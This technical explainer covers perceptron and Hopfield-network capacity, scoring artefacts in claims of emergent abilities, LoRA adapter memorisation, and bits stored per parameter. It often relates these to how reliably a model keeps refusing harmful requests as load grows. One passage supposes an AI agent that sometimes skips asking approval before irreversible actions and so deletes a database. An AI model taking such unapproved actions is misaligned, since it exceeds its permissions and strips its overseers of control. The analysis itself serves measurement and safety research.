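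Györgyi and Reimann also tried to reach this minimum error share of 0.136 in simulated neurons with 500 and 1,000 weights. Their program repeatedly picked the failing pattern closest to the required margin and adjusted the weights in its favour. After about a day on 28 computers, it had reduced the share of errors to 0.15. An earlier simulation by others had got no lower than 0.21. Györgyi and Reimann were not certain why their program didn't reach the minimum, but they suspected that finding the best weights is an NP-complete problem, one for which no fast general method is known.

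The full theory also changes the predicted errors. At a load of 3 with κ = 0, the best weights leave no pattern at a distance between about −0.72 and 0 from the boundary, so each pattern is either stored or missed by at least about 0.72. Individual patterns can therefore fail badly even while the overall score hardly changes.

At very high loads, the neuron performs only slightly better than chance. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), its advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√α, so quadrupling the load α halves that advantage. Calculations that assume replica symmetry give the wrong rate.

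### Weights with only two values

Computers store weights with limited precision. The extreme case is the binary perceptron (also called the Ising perceptron), in which each weight must be +1 or −1. The allowed weight vectors are then the 2^N corners of a cube instead of a whole sphere, and V is the number of corners that satisfy every pattern.

N binary weights can hold only N bits, so the capacity cannot exceed 1 pattern per weight. Yet Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation, in which the overlap q between solutions reaches 1 at capacity, gave 4/π, or about 1.27.

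Krauth and Mézard found that, as the load increases, the logarithm of the number of solutions falls to zero at a load of 0.833 and then becomes negative, which is impossible for the logarithm of a count. The solutions therefore run out at 0.833, long before q reaches 1. Lucibello and Malatesta give the typical distance between two solutions at that load as 0.218, meaning that they still differ in more than a fifth of their weights.

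A geometric argument gives nearly the same value. At a load of 0.85, the region of solutions fills only about 2^(−N) of the sphere. If the 2^N corners of the cube were scattered at random relative to this region, about one would fall inside it. This estimate differs slightly from 0.833 because the region's shape is not completely random.

This transition is discontinuous in one respect, because in Krauth and Mézard's solution the overlap between two of the best settings jumps from 0.56 to 1 as the load passes the limit. But the smallest achievable share of errors again rises from zero without a jump. An order parameter that describes the weights can therefore jump while the neuron's performance barely changes. A discontinuous transition is evidence of an abrupt collapse only if the quantity that jumps measures the behaviour itself.

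### The state of the proofs

For 37 years the value of 0.833 was predicted but not fully proved. In the late 1990s mathematicians could show only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that solutions exist with non-vanishing probability at loads below Krauth and Mézard's value, provided a certain explicit function has the shape that numerical plots suggest. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) and later work showed that this probability drops sharply from near 1 to near 0 as the load increases, so a non-vanishing probability below the limit implies a probability near 1.

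The upper bound took longer to prove. The best explicit bound was initially 0.9963. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) lowered it to 0.847 using Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem about the spherical perceptron. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, then proved the matching bound of 0.833, subject to a different numerical condition on a function of two variables.

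Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, gave a computer-assisted proof of both conditions. His programs compute a guaranteed bound on every rounding error. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 and is the same for a wide range of random inputs.

Chen and Mourrat report that in September 2026 OpenAI proved formulas for the free energy of both the binary and the spherical perceptron at every temperature and every load, including loads beyond capacity. The free energy combines the number of errors with the number of settings that make them, so it can be used to calculate the average share of errors.

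### Solutions that training can't find

A proof that a solution exists does not provide a way to find it. For the spherical perceptron below capacity, standard algorithms find a solution in a reasonable time because the region of solutions is convex, though they slow down near capacity. The classic perceptron rule corrects the weights after each wrong output, and a theorem guarantees that it needs at most N/κ² corrections, where κ is the best available margin. With the margins above, this limit is about 5N corrections at a load of 1, 29N at 1.5 and 960N at 1.9.

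With binary weights, however, Gong and Li proved in October 2026 that almost every solution is isolated, at every load above zero at which solutions exist. Getting from a typical solution to another would require flipping some fixed share of all the weights at once, because every weight affects every pattern. In a neuron with N weights, about √N patterns are so close to the boundary that flipping a single weight could push them over it. For 10,000 weights, that means roughly 100 patterns, all of which would have to stay on the correct side after the flip.

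Efficient algorithms find solutions at loads above zero in experiments, and provably do so at small loads, even though such a landscape looks hopeless for a search that improves the weights in small steps. Physicists have proposed that these algorithms end up in rare, dense regions where many solutions lie close together. Gong and Li describe a result by Abbe, Li and Sly that supports this. At small loads, a cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the cube, and one can move through it by flipping one weight at a time. Gong and Li's theorem implies that such clusters contain only a vanishing share of all solutions.

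They also combine it with another recent theorem, for Gaussian inputs, about stable algorithms, whose output changes very little when the patterns change slightly. Any stable algorithm that reliably succeeds must find one of the rare solutions that have close neighbours. Nobody has yet established the load at which efficient algorithms stop working, or whether the dense regions disappear at the same load.

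Gardner's volume weights all solutions equally, so it describes the typical ones. A training method that only finds rare solutions may start to fail at a load well below α_c, and the solutions it does find may have different margins from typical ones.

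## How can a real jump be told from a measurement effect?

Physicists who study a Hopfield network know to measure its overlap with a stored pattern. Someone testing a language model usually has only a curve of test scores against load, and its shape depends on the scoring method as well as the model. The scoring method can make a gradual loss look abrupt or a real jump look gradual.

### Scores that require everything to be right

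Suppose a company gives a model 80 rules for its replies and accepts a reply only if it keeps all of them. If the model keeps each rule with probability p, and the failures are independent, the share of acceptable replies is p⁸⁰. Now let the load rise, for instance because the documents in the prompt get longer, so that p slowly falls:

| Success rate per rule | Rules broken per reply, on average | Replies that keep all 80 rules |
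|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 98% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 97% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 95% | 4 | 1.7% |

When a reply must follow 80 rules, a fall in the success rate per rule from 99 to 95 per cent cuts the share of perfect replies by a factor of 27, although nothing in the model has changed abruptly. Where the drop occurs depends on the number of rules. Half of the replies are perfect at 99.1 per cent success per rule with 80 rules, and at 91.7 per cent with 8 rules. Small samples make the drop look even sharper. With 80 rules and 95 per cent success per rule, a test of 50 replies has a 43 per cent chance of containing no perfect reply, and the tester may then report that the ability has gone.

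*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses "phase transition" to describe the gap that opens between the two kinds of score as instructions are added, even though the score per instruction falls gradually.

Failures are rarely independent in practice, and this usually makes the drop in success less steep. In the *Sanzaru* (2026) benchmark, teams of AI models have to work out how to communicate before they can cut the right wires. Teams succeeded 79 per cent of the time when the task required one cut. If the cuts were independent, teams would succeed at five cuts 31 per cent of the time. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time, because a team that had got its first cut right could reuse the same procedure.

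All-or-nothing scoring can also hide a real jump. For example, a tester might count a pattern in a Hopfield network of 1,000 units as recalled only if every unit is right. If errors are scattered at random at the rates the theory gives, the score would be almost 100 per cent at a load of 0.05, 37 per cent at 0.10 and 0.2 per cent at 0.13. The tester would see a sharp drop while the network was still recalling its patterns almost perfectly, and would miss the collapse at 0.138 because the score was already close to zero.

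### Are emergent abilities artefacts?

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute over emergent abilities, which large language models have and smaller models of the same family lack. Several groups had reported that these abilities appear suddenly at a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. They assumed that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all of its L tokens are right, accuracy is roughly that chance raised to the power L, so it stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply.

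"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports three tests of the idea that abrupt jumps in ability come from the choice of score. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly as the models grew when answers had four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth, and a larger test set showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The second test surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The third test deliberately produced "emergent" abilities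 in small image networks. Their reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off jumped.

The third test proves that scoring alone can create an abrupt change. The GPT-3 test is weaker evidence that the underlying curve is smooth, because only four model sizes were publicly available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and his co-authors also said that language models might still have genuine emergent abilities.

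One criticism concerns their statistics. They searched BIG-Bench for jumps using an emergence score, which divides the total improvement by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The median step is 10 points, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the final 70-point jump.

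Other critics looked for sharp changes under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results against overall prediction error instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve on two collections of exam questions once that error fell below a certain value. This rules out the simplest version of the mirage argument. But a curve can be flat and then start to rise without a jump, because only its slope has to change suddenly, as in a continuous transition.

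Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, come closer to showing a real jump. They followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested single prompts such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps later. But a gradual change in the model's internal scores can also produce a steep rise in probability. With two candidate tokens, moving the correct token's score from 3 below the other's to 3 above it raises its probability from 5 to 95 per cent. Their second experiment is therefore more convincing. They took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, from the later copy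 and imposed them on the earlier one. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so something specific inside the model had changed in that short interval.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. All this work is about abilities that appear as models get larger or train for longer. Testing whether abilities disappear abruptly under load needs separate experiments, and the same scoring problem will affect those too.

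### Jumps that averaging hides

A model might refuse ten harmful prompts and lose each refusal completely at a different load, the first at 10 instructions, the second at 20, and so on up to 100. Its average refusal rate would then fall in a straight line, by ten percentage points per step, even though each refusal was lost in a jump.

An average curve can differ in shape from every curve that goes into it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives an example from repeated attempts at maths problems and at jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). For any one problem or prompt, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over many problems or prompts usually approaches 100 per cent much more slowly, as a power law, because a few of them almost never succeed. Averaging can also hide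 jumps during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that groups training examples by how the model's error on them changes over time. The method found concepts that models had learned abruptly while the overall error curve showed nothing unusual.

Averaging over training runs has a similar effect. Each run has a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one successful on the longer sums and one unsuccessful. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The successful cluster appeared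 suddenly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's error on the worst token of each answer. The clusters remained. They also appeared in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer with a different seed each time, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some stayed near zero and the others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent, all copies reached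 about that level or higher. The gap therefore mostly separates copies that had relearned the answer format from copies that had not. A continuous measure of error on the questions also had two clusters, while error on ordinary training text had only one. For the questions, a statistical test put the chance of a single-peaked distribution producing such data at less than one in a thousand.

These experiments varied the size and training data of many models, but none raised the load on a finished model until it lost a skill. They do show that a developer who trains one model sees only one draw from a distribution of possible outcomes. At a given load, one model could keep a behaviour that another trained with the same recipe loses completely, while the average over a hundred such models would decline gradually as the load rose.

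### Four tests

An experimenter can separate these cases with four tests:

| Test | Hopfield network | Smooth decline |
|---|---|---|
| Score each item separately and continuously | The overlap stays above 0.96, then drops to a low value | Each item's score falls gradually and the cliff disappears |
| Compare many runs at one load near the drop | Two clusters with few runs in between | One cluster, which moves as the load changes |
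| Repeat the test with larger networks | The drop gets steeper without limit | The curve settles at a fixed slope |
| Raise the load, then lower it again | A lost pattern does not return at the load where it vanished | The score follows the same curve in both directions |

The easiest test is to plot a continuous score for each prompt separately, which an experimenter can often do with existing outputs. Marking answers right or wrong is not enough, even for a single prompt. If a model always picks its highest-scoring token, its answer flips when the margin between the right token and its closest rival crosses zero, even if that margin has been shrinking smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a smooth hidden score and a fixed threshold produce a step. For a refusal, the score to plot is therefore the margin between refusing and complying.

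One test for a real jump is whether scores near the limit form two clusters. Simulations by Stiefvater and colleagues showed that Hopfield networks pass this test, but it can mislead with language models because a yes-or-no score always has two clusters, and so does a mixture of easy and hard prompts. The comparison should use a continuous score and the same prompts in every run. Clusters across training seeds should not count as evidence that any one model collapses.

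**Steepening with size.** *A generalized Hopfield model to store and retrieve mismatched memory patterns* (2022) uses a formula for how the drop sharpens. If f is the share of runs that still recall the pattern, then just above the limit

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a − b(α − α_c)N,

where a and b are constants. Because the load appears only in the product (α − α_c)N, a network ten times larger has an uncertain zone ten times narrower. Fitted to simulations, the formula puts the limit at 0.1404 ± 0.0010, close to the theoretical value. A highly diluted network with the same Hebb rule would not sharpen like this, since its overlap declines smoothly even at infinite size. With language models the test is harder to run. Models of different sizes often differ in their training too, and a checklist that grows with the model steepens the curve by itself, so its length has to stay fixed.

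In a system with hysteresis, the state at a given load depends on whether the load is rising or falling. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) describes a simulated network of spiking nerve cells with a quiet and an active state. As the input slowly rose and then fell, the network switched states at different input values, because a barrier separates the two states. A system that merely reacts slowly also lags behind a changing load, but the difference disappears if the load changes slowly enough.

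A Hopfield network below its limit also has two kinds of resting state, one near the pattern and one far from it, and its starting state determines which it reaches. If an experimenter overloads the network until it loses a pattern and then removes some of the others, the units stay in the wrong state, but resetting them to the pattern restores recall at once. The hysteresis is in the state of the units and does not change the weights. By analogy, a language model that fails under a crowded prompt starts fresh in a new conversation, so a test for hysteresis would have to remove the extra instructions within the same conversation. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the path dependence that *The Viscosity of Logic* reports there could arise simply because further training does not take the weights back along the same path.

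### Smooth declines can be just as harmful

Suppose an AI agent should ask before every irreversible action, and a job has 80 of them. If the agent remembers to ask 99 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one unapproved action is 55 per cent. If it remembers 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 98 per cent. The all-or-nothing score is right here because one deleted database is enough to do the damage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point about the mirage debate that the choice of score also depends on what counts as mastering a task.

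A smooth decline, however, is easier to forecast. Suppose the agent's error rate per action is 0.25 per cent at low load and doubles with each step up in load, to 0.5 and then 1 per cent. If the trend continues, the next two steps will raise it to 2 and then 4 per cent, and the share of jobs without a mistake will fall from 45 per cent to 20 and then 4 per cent. The developer can calculate this in advance if the tests record errors per action and include enough actions to measure such low rates.

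The same method fails for a Hopfield network. Its share of wrong units roughly doubles between loads of 0.12 and 0.13, from 0.34 to 0.64 per cent. Continuing that trend gives about 2 per cent at a load of 0.15, but at that load the network has lost the pattern altogether.

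## Does the capacity calculation hold in a language model?

Gardner's method applies to a single layer of adjustable weights that must meet a list of conditions. A language model has many layers, but an experimenter can freeze everything except one small part. Stepanyants and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and calculated the length of text that a LoRA adapter in a single layer can memorise.

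### Storing a story in one layer

The adapter changes one weight matrix in the model's last MLP block, the final processing step before the output. The matrix produces N = 4,096 numbers, called feature neurons, and a frozen readout turns these into a score for each of the M = 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The model outputs the token with the highest score. The adapter's contribution passes through a bottleneck of R numbers, where R is the adapter's rank, which was 2 in the experiments with the full model.

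With R = 2, we can draw the bottleneck on paper. The adapter turns the text so far into an arrow x, and it gives each token n an arrow hₙ. The token's score is

score of n = bₙ + hₙ · x,

where bₙ comes from the frozen model. The product hₙ · x is large if both arrows are long and point the same way. The longest token arrow has length 1 by convention.

A pattern is one position in the story, made up of the text so far and the token that should follow. The story has P positions, so the load is P/N. At each position, the correct token T must beat every other token n by a margin κ:

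x̂ · (h_T − hₙ) + (b_T − bₙ)/|x| ≥ κ.

Here |x| is the length of x, and x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Dividing by |x| prevents the adapter from increasing its margin just by making its own scores larger. A 600-token story imposes about 77 million of these conditions.

The stories were Wikipedia articles about events after the model's training cut-off. The researchers raised the load by reducing the number of feature neurons the adapter could use, while keeping the length at 600 tokens.

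### The adapter without the frozen model

Suppose first that the frozen model contributes nothing, so every b is zero. The token whose arrow reaches furthest in the direction x̂ then wins. With hundreds of tokens to store, the correct tokens' arrows must all end on a circle of radius 1, and all other arrows must end inside it. The best possible margin between a correct token and its neighbour on the circle is about 2π²/P², where P counts only distinct tokens because repeated tokens can share an arrow. A 600-token story has about 300 distinct tokens, so the best margin is about 0.0002.

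If the vocabulary contained only the story's own tokens, capacity would follow from counting. The adapter has RN weights on the output side, and placing an arrow on the circle imposes one condition, so up to RN tokens would fit. The other tokens in the vocabulary reduce this, because the adapter must keep their arrows short. When M is much larger than N, the replica method gives

α_c ≈ R / (2 ln(M/N)).

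We can read this formula as a budget, like the one for the single neuron. The adapter's weights also give the unwanted tokens arrows of random length, and larger weights make more of these arrows stick out of the circle. The adapter can individually correct only on the order of N of them, which limits the sum of its squared weights to about RN/(2 ln(M/N)). Bringing one correct token to the edge of the circle uses about 1 unit of this budget.

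Capacity depends on vocabulary size only through a logarithm, so doubling the vocabulary would lower the capacity of an adapter on 750 neurons by 12 per cent. The formula gives that adapter a capacity of 0.2 distinct tokens per neuron, but the formula is accurate only for extremely large vocabularies. The full calculation gives about 0.4, or 0.8 if repeated tokens are counted.

The full calculation needs replica symmetry breaking. If the direction x̂ for each position is fixed in advance, the good weight settings form a single connected region, and the simplest replica calculation agrees well with simulations. Real fine-tuning also sets the directions, so two good solutions may place the same tokens in a different order around the circle, and the region breaks into separate pieces. One step of symmetry breaking brings the theory much closer to the simulations but doesn't change the logarithmic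 formula. Because the region is in pieces, training may also miss the best solution, so a measured capacity could be too low.

### What the frozen model adds

Restoring the frozen model's scores raised the capacity in four test stories from about 0.8 to between 3 and 5, and the largest margin from about 0.0002 to 0.22. The starting figure in each case is a theoretical value for the adapter alone. The capacity and margin increased because the frozen model, though not trained on the article, has learned enough English to rank the correct token above nearly all others. The adapter therefore only has to raise the correct token above the few wrong ones ranked higher at each position.

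Stepanyants and colleagues captured this in a simpler model, in which the correct token has one rival. The frozen model puts the rival ahead by Δ and all other tokens behind by 1. At best, the adapter can point the correct token's arrow along x̂ and the rival's the opposite way, a difference of 2. The correct token then beats the rival by 2 − Δ/|x| and the strongest of the other tokens by 1/|x|. A stronger adapter, with larger |x|, does better against the rival but makes less use of the frozen model's help against the rest. The two margins are equal at

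κ_max = 2/(1 + Δ).

This does not shrink as the story gets longer. With many positions, the largest Δ sets the limit, and a margin of 0.22 corresponds to a Δ of about 8. Across 104 stories, the text's predictability under the frozen model explained 60 per cent of the variation in the largest margin.

As in the classical formula, capacity in this setting is therefore proportional to R and inversely proportional to a logarithm of the vocabulary size. But the constant of proportionality depends on what the model has already learned, so N, M and R alone would not have predicted a capacity of 3 to 5.

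### A smooth margin and an abrupt failure

The margin falls continuously to zero as the load approaches capacity. This happens in the adapter alone, in the simplified model with one rival and in Llama itself, as it does in Gardner's single neuron. Measuring the margin would therefore reveal an approaching limit while every top-ranked token was still correct.

The study stops at the capacity limit, so it does not show how many tokens the adapter would get wrong just beyond it. A single neuron makes very few errors just past its limit. But a language model feeds each token it produces back into its input, and this adapter was trained only on the exact text of the story. After one wrong token, it has to continue from text it has never seen, and the output becomes incoherent. One error can therefore make the rest of the story wrong, much as feedback spreads errors in a Hopfield network.

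Stepanyants and colleagues tested this by adding randomness while keeping the load fixed. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. As the temperature rose, the chance of reproducing a whole story dropped abruptly. It fell below one half at temperatures of 0.02 to 0.04 with the frozen model's help, and at about 0.0002 without it. At a temperature of 0.5, the text diverged from the story after the first word.

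This drop is partly due to all-or-nothing scoring. For an even chance of getting all 600 tokens right, the error rate per token must be below about 0.12 per cent. At a fixed temperature, a rising load should produce a similar drop before the capacity limit, because it shrinks the margin that protects against random choices. The researchers did not test this.

### Picking an answer or reconstructing it

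The adapter stores so much partly because it only has to rank the correct token first, whereas a Hopfield network has to restore every unit of a pattern. Qiao (2025) worked out how much this difference matters for linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a single matrix, in *Attention as Conditioning*. Each item consists of a key and a value, both lists of d numbers, and the matrix is the sum of all key–value products. To recall a value, the model multiplies its key by the matrix, and the other items add crosstalk to the result.

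If keys and values are random and of length 1, the mean squared error of a recalled value is exactly (n − 1)/d for n items. With d = 256, the error reaches 25 per cent of the value's squared length at 65 items. The number of values the matrix can reproduce to a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to d. If the model only has to pick the right value from those stored, the number it can store grows at least as fast as d²/log d. In Qiao's simulations, doubling d multiplied the capacity for reproducing values by 2.1 and the capacity for picking the right one by 3.6.

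The error in a reconstructed value grows in step with the load, so by that measure this memory degrades gradually. A test that only checks which value is closest to the reconstruction could show a perfect score up to a much higher load.

These results depend on the keys overlapping little. The same matrix can hold one item or dozens, depending on how similar its keys are. One common way of processing the keys makes all their entries positive, which gives pairs of keys an average overlap of 0.685. With these keys, the matrix could reproduce only one value accurately at every size up to d = 256, and it could pick correctly among no more than five. Subtracting the mean from the keys largely restored the original capacities.

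Standard attention, which Llama uses, keeps every earlier token separately instead of adding them into a single sum, so these limits don't apply to it directly. The distinction between choosing correctly and keeping an accurate record still matters for safety-relevant behaviours. Refusing or complying is a choice between a few options, and a model may still choose correctly when its internal record of the relevant instruction has become inaccurate.

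### What the adapter study leaves out

Some of the assumptions in the adapter calculation are harmless. For example, the theory treats the readout as random, but its predictions stayed close to the results when the simplified model was simulated with the real readouts of Llama and three other language models. The stories were real text, and the frozen model's scores account for much of their structure.

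Other assumptions limit what we can learn about safety from the study. The adapter changes one layer, while fine-tuning usually changes many. It also stores only one story, and none of the 77 million conditions constrains the model's behaviour on other text. An adapter could therefore meet every condition with a good margin and still disrupt refusals.

The load also stayed low unless the researchers restricted the adapter. With all 4,096 feature neurons available, a 600-token story is a load of only 0.15. If the measured capacity of 3 to 5 held at that size, even this very thin adapter could store 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, provided the layer had enough inputs to distinguish all the positions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a few short documents is probably far below this limit, so if the model's refusals fail, the cause is likely something other than a lack of capacity.

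The largest gap is in what counts as an item. Each position in a story is a separate fact to memorise, unless the model can already guess the text there. A habit of refusing harmful requests applies to many requests the model has never seen, so it must be at least partly a rule.

### Learning a rule

Physicists use two artificial neurons to study how a rule is learned. One, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. The other, the student, is given the inputs and labels and has to find weights that reproduce the labels. Physicists then measure how often the student labels new inputs differently from the teacher. Because the teacher's weights fit every example, no number of examples can exceed the student's capacity.

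*Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reports that if the weights can take any value, the student's error falls smoothly, eventually in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If each weight must be +1 or −1, the error can drop in a single jump. Géza Györgyi and others found this transition in 1990. In the version that Lucibello and Malatesta solve, the transition occurs at 1.245 examples per weight. Their equations imply that a typical student that fits all its examples gets about 26 per cent of new inputs wrong just before the transition and none just after it.

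The error jumps because the examples rule out near-copies of the teacher early. For a neuron with 10,000 weights and 12,500 examples, a student that differs from the teacher in one weight disagrees with it on about 0.6 per cent of inputs, or about 80 of the examples, and so doesn't fit them. The last wrong students to be ruled out are very different from the teacher, and after that only the teacher is left.

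Mathematicians confirmed that such a transition exists. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight, the chance that any neuron other than the teacher still fits the examples becomes tiny as the network grows. Lyuu and Rivin showed in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the expected number of such neurons falls to zero above 1.448 examples per weight. This threshold is higher than 1.245 because, as with the average Gardner volume, a few unusual sets of examples dominate the average.

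Even past the transition, a search for the teacher can get stuck among poor students. In the theory, this trap disappears only at about 1.49 examples per weight. Two students with the same data could therefore end up with very different error rates.

This is a real jump in behaviour, but in the opposite direction from the Hopfield collapse, because more examples make the student better. The jump also depends on two-valued weights, which ordinary language models do not have. So it does not directly support the idea that overload makes a learned rule vanish.

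### A rule with exceptions

A model that follows a general rule against explaining how to make poisons may also have to memorise a list of particular chemicals. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines both tasks in one calculation. A teacher labels most of the examples using a rule, and the rest, called facts, are labelled by coin toss. The student isn't told which are which, but must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the facts.

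For a single neuron with freely adjustable weights, their formula gives the largest load at which some setting fits every example. Solving it for several mixtures gives:

| Share of facts | Examples per weight at the limit | Facts per weight at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 0.09 |

The neuron has Gardner's capacity of 2 when all the examples are facts. As the share of facts shrinks, it can fit more examples in total, and there is no limit when none are facts. But it can hold far fewer facts, because weights that follow the rule are a poor starting point for exceptions to it. The number of examples therefore isn't a good measure of how close a network is to its limit unless we also know how many are exceptions.

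Settings that let a single neuron reproduce the facts make it less accurate on the rule, and the setting that is best for the rule gets many facts wrong. Much wider networks largely avoid this conflict. Farné and colleagues analysed networks with a random first layer and a trained second one. In the limit of infinite width, these networks can reproduce all the facts at any load. With a suitable response in the first layer, they can do so without losing accuracy on the rule, at least when training minimises squared error.

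The experiments also used photographs, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were random labels for cars. Methods with a fixed first stage showed a similar conflict between learning the rule and memorising the facts, while deeper networks that learned their own image representations showed much less. A large language model is closer to these deeper networks than to the single neuron, so a hard limit on learning the rule and exceptions together is less likely at ordinary loads.

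### When shared structure cancels the load

Structure among the items can even make the load almost irrelevant. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) describes a network that receives only damaged copies of the patterns it has to recall, several for each pattern. One step of attention compares a new damaged copy with all the stored ones and averages those that resemble it.

Suppose there are 16 copies of each pattern, each with about 74 per cent of its units correct. For a Hebb-rule network, Alemanno's formulas then give an overlap with the hidden pattern of 0.84 at a load of 0.05 and 0.60 at a load of 0.2. For attention in a network of 4,000 units, the overlap is about 0.93 at both loads. Attention gives the other patterns almost no weight, so crosstalk from them is negligible.

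Attention works this well only within a range of settings, which widens as the network grows. The patterns blur together if attention spreads its weight too widely. If it concentrates its weight too strongly, it returns the nearest stored copy, including any damage, so the network has memorised an example instead of recovering what the examples share.

### Which conclusions carry over to refusals

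Gardner's limit still applies to the cases a network has to memorise individually. But α_c is useful for a real model only if someone can separate those cases from the ones a rule covers.

The margin also becomes harder to interpret. When a network is storing random items, a shrinking margin means that it is approaching its limit. But the best margin also shrinks when a network is learning a rule, because more examples fall close to the boundary. In that case the margin never reaches zero, and the network keeps improving. If a developer adds borderline requests to the refusal training and the smallest margin falls, the model could therefore be running out of capacity or learning the rule more precisely. Refusal rates on new requests would help to distinguish the two, since they should improve only if the model is learning the rule.

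## What happens when a model is trained to store more than it can hold?

Gardner counted patterns, each with a required output chosen at random from two equally likely values. Each output carries one bit of information, so her capacity of 2 patterns per weight is also 2 bits per weight. Facts and sentences carry different amounts of information, so the number of items stored is a poor measure of how full a language model is. Researchers therefore measure its capacity in bits.

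### Counting bits with random data

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule connects the tokens, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, and each sequence carries 704. If training raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 2, the model has stored 10 of that token's 11 bits. Adding up the stored bits across the dataset gives the total the model has memorised.

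This total grew with the dataset and then levelled off, averaging 3.5 bits per parameter in models that use 16 bits for each parameter, and 3.8 in models that use 32. Morris and colleagues quote a figure of about 3.6. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from models with 100,000 to 20 million. They used the largest models to test a related prediction about how easily one can tell whether a text was in the training data.

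Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can store about 2 bits per parameter of facts such as a country's capital, even after each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But filling a model takes a lot of repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), the number of facts a model could hold kept growing until training had gone through the data about 1,000 times. A model trained on each fact only a few times may store far less than its capacity.

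Models in everyday use also show evidence of a limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions, many of them obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Size therefore still limits how many facts a model stores, although this does not show that any of these models is full.

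### Past the limit

Morris and colleagues describe the curve with a simple formula. The number of bits memorised is the information in the data or the model's capacity, whichever is smaller. When they tested the formula by lengthening the sequences, it was off by 1.7 per cent on average. Past the limit, the total stays constant and the model divides it about equally between the items, so each item gets a smaller share as more arrive. We can work out what this means for the random sequences if every token loses the same number of bits:

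| Data, as a multiple of capacity | Bits kept per sequence | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 704 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 640 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 563 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 469 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 352 | 2% |

The number of bits kept per sequence starts to fall at the limit but does not jump, as in a continuous transition. The probability of the right token falls much faster, because each lost bit halves it. With 10 per cent too much data, a model that picks tokens according to its probabilities would almost never reproduce a whole sequence, so an all-or-nothing score would collapse.

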